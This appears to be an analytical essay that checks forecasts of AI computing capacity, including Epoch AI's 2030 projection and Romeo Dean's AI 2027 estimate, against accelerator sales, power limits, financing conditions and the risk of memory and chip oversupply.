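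*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, examined whether AI training runs could keep growing at their recent rate through 2030. It covered four possible limits: chips, power, data and the time signals take to travel between chips. It projected that accelerator production would grow 30% to 100% a year, in line with growth in packaging and HBM production, and added gains from better hardware. Its central estimate was that one developer could have 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run in 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

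CoWoS capacity has grown faster than the top of that production range. It was about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and is expected to be 130,000 at the end of 2026, an increase of 108% a year. But accelerators per wafer fell over the same period, so the number of chips probably grew at a rate within the range.

The second forecast is Romeo Dean's, written for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. Dean started from a world stock of 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and projected 100 million by December 2027, or growth of about 2.25 times a year. He split that growth into 1.65 times from chip production and 1.35 times from better chips.

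Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that 16 million were operating, assuming it takes one quarter to bring new chips online. The difference implies sales of about 4 million in the last quarter of 2025. The table extends those quarterly sales forwards and backwards, assuming they grow 2.5-fold each year, and compares the resulting totals with Dean's forecast.

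| Date | Dean's forecast, interpolated | Total sold, from Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 10 million | 10 million |
| December 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| December 2026 | 41 million | 49 million |
| December 2027 | About 100 million | 103–122 million |

The lower total for 2027 uses the HBM-limited case above, and the higher one assumes that sales again grow 2.5 times. Both exceed Dean's forecast, although chips sold in the last months of 2027 won't be operating by December. The HBM-limited total would be somewhat below 100 million if it included only operating chips.

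Dean's forecast and his split of growth between better chips and more production have both done well so far. Computing power per CoWoS wafer has risen by about as much as he expected from better chips, while wafer output has grown faster than his figure for production. But March 2025 was his starting point, so the match for that month isn't evidence of forecasting skill, and less than two years have passed since then. Most of Epoch AI's estimates also have an uncertainty range of about a factor of two, so a difference of 10–20% is too small to count as an error.

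The 2024 forecast can't be fully scored until 2030, but sales have made its central estimate easier to reach. If the computing power sold each year grows by a factor of only 1.6 annually after 2026, the world total would be about 480 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, and a single training run would need about a fifth of that to reach the central estimate of 100 million. If sales keep growing by a factor of 2.5 annually, a fifth of the total would be nearly 400 million, the top of the forecast's range. The wide range was therefore a fair description of the uncertainty, most of which remains.

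Extrapolating from the past growth of the existing stock would have given a worse forecast. According to Epoch AI, the total stock has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, but that average includes the surge of 2023. Applying it to 2026 would give 66 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, a third more than the estimate based on recent sales.

### Power and data centres

Nvidia records a sale when it delivers an accelerator, but the accelerator provides no computing power until it is installed in a building with electricity. Nvidia said in August that each gigawatt of Rubin systems would bring it about $40 billion of revenue. In the October quarter, 93% of its revenue came from data centres. If that share holds, then at $40 billion per gigawatt the fiscal 2028 forecast implies enough hardware for about 17 gigawatts of new data-centre power, compared with roughly 10 gigawatts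 in fiscal 2027.

If Nvidia raised prices by 42%, the same revenue would need only about 12 gigawatts of power. The power limit therefore matters most in the scenario where chip supply grows fastest.

Epoch AI multiplies the chips' rated power by 2.5 to estimate a whole data centre's power needs, while the documentation for its sales database suggests a total of roughly twice the chips' rating. A 1-gigawatt site can therefore support between 400 and 500 megawatts of accelerators.

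Delays in bringing chips online lower the amount of computing power in use, but they don't necessarily slow its growth. If chips take one quarter to come online, about 39 million of the estimated 49 million H100-equivalents will be operating at the end of 2026. If they take two quarters, only 31 million will be. Once the delay holds steady at two quarters, the number operating grows as fast as sales did two quarters earlier.

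Long delays would eventually reduce sales too, because customers wouldn't keep paying for chips they couldn't install. Nvidia says its forecast accounts for how ready data centres are, and it first supplies customers who have their sites and funding ready. That makes its forecast more credible, but it also means a customer's failure to finish a building may be hard to see in Nvidia's results, because another customer can take the chips.

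### Financing and share prices

Money could run short before electricity does. A June 2026 Epoch AI analysis, listed on its *AI data centers* page, found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The five companies could still borrow, but lenders and shareholders would then have more influence over how much they build.

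Shares tied to AI then fell sharply. In December, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* that the PHLX index of chip companies had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Nvidia raised its forecast while prices were falling, and lower share prices don't cancel orders. But they make raising money by selling shares more expensive, and they may make lenders more cautious.

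The smaller cloud companies that rent out Nvidia's chips are more exposed than Microsoft or Alphabet because they depend more on borrowing. Nvidia's guarantees, which totalled $118 billion in November, help some of its customers get financing.

Kress said on the November call that the cloud industry has $2.5 trillion of unfilled orders, up from $2 trillion three months earlier. These orders make a sudden stop in 2027 less likely. But they depend on customers being able to pay, and AI developers that lose money need new financing to honour long contracts.

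A financing squeeze in early 2027 would mainly lower prices and move chips between customers that year, because most of the wafers and memory for 2027 are already on order. It could reduce the number of accelerators much more in 2028 and 2029, because suppliers would still have time to postpone the tools and buildings for those years.

### Continued shortage or overbuilding

The best evidence for a continued shortage is rising rental prices for existing accelerators. According to Kress, customers were renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips at up to twice the original price, and the rental price of a B300 had risen more than 60% since its launch. Older chips normally lose value when better ones appear. Renters have no obvious reason to pay more for computing power they can't use, so inflated orders are a less plausible explanation for these prices than for a supplier's order book.

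Kress chose examples that favoured Nvidia, and "up to" twice may describe only a few contracts. But the examples fit other evidence. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimated that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Nvidia said token prices had fallen nearly 60% since May while rental prices rose, which suggests cheaper AI services were attracting enough new use to absorb the supply.

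Suppliers could overbuild even if AI use keeps growing. Suppose supply meets 85% of demand in fiscal 2028, as Nvidia's August statement implied, and then grows 60% the next year. Demand would have to grow 36% that year to match supply. Slower growth would produce a surplus, even if it were still fast compared with most industries. Suppliers will choose much of their 2028 and 2029 capacity in 2026 and 2027, before they know how fast demand will grow.

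Memory makers have repeatedly misjudged demand. Micron's revenue fell from $30.4 billion in its 2018 fiscal year to $21.4 billion in 2020, after cloud companies and other buyers had built up stocks during a shortage. It recovered to $30.8 billion in 2022, then halved to $15.5 billion in 2023 as demand for phones and PCs weakened and customers used up their stocks. Both declines came mostly from lower prices, as memory makers still shipped large amounts of memory.

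The conditions behind those cycles exist again. Prices are very high, orders are inflated, and new plants will add most of their output in 2028 or later. Long-term contracts give the memory makers more protection than they had in 2018 or 2022, but only until the contracts expire.

TSMC is less likely to cause a glut of its own. It has few direct competitors, plans for less demand than its customers forecast, and can use N3 lines to make phone chips or processors if accelerator demand weakens. A memory surplus could help TSMC for a while, because chip designers could then use logic dies and packaging that had been held up by a lack of HBM.

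An oversupply of accelerators would reduce revenue before it slowed the growth of computing power. If prices fell 30% while the number of accelerators sold grew 30%, revenue would drop 9%, but a 40% improvement in performance per chip would still increase the computing power sold by 82%. Suppliers would probably then cut investment, and computing growth would slow a year or more later. A fall in Nvidia's revenue would therefore be weak evidence that AI computing had stopped growing. Nvidia's forecast of 75% revenue growth is also a poor measure of how many more accelerators the industry will make.
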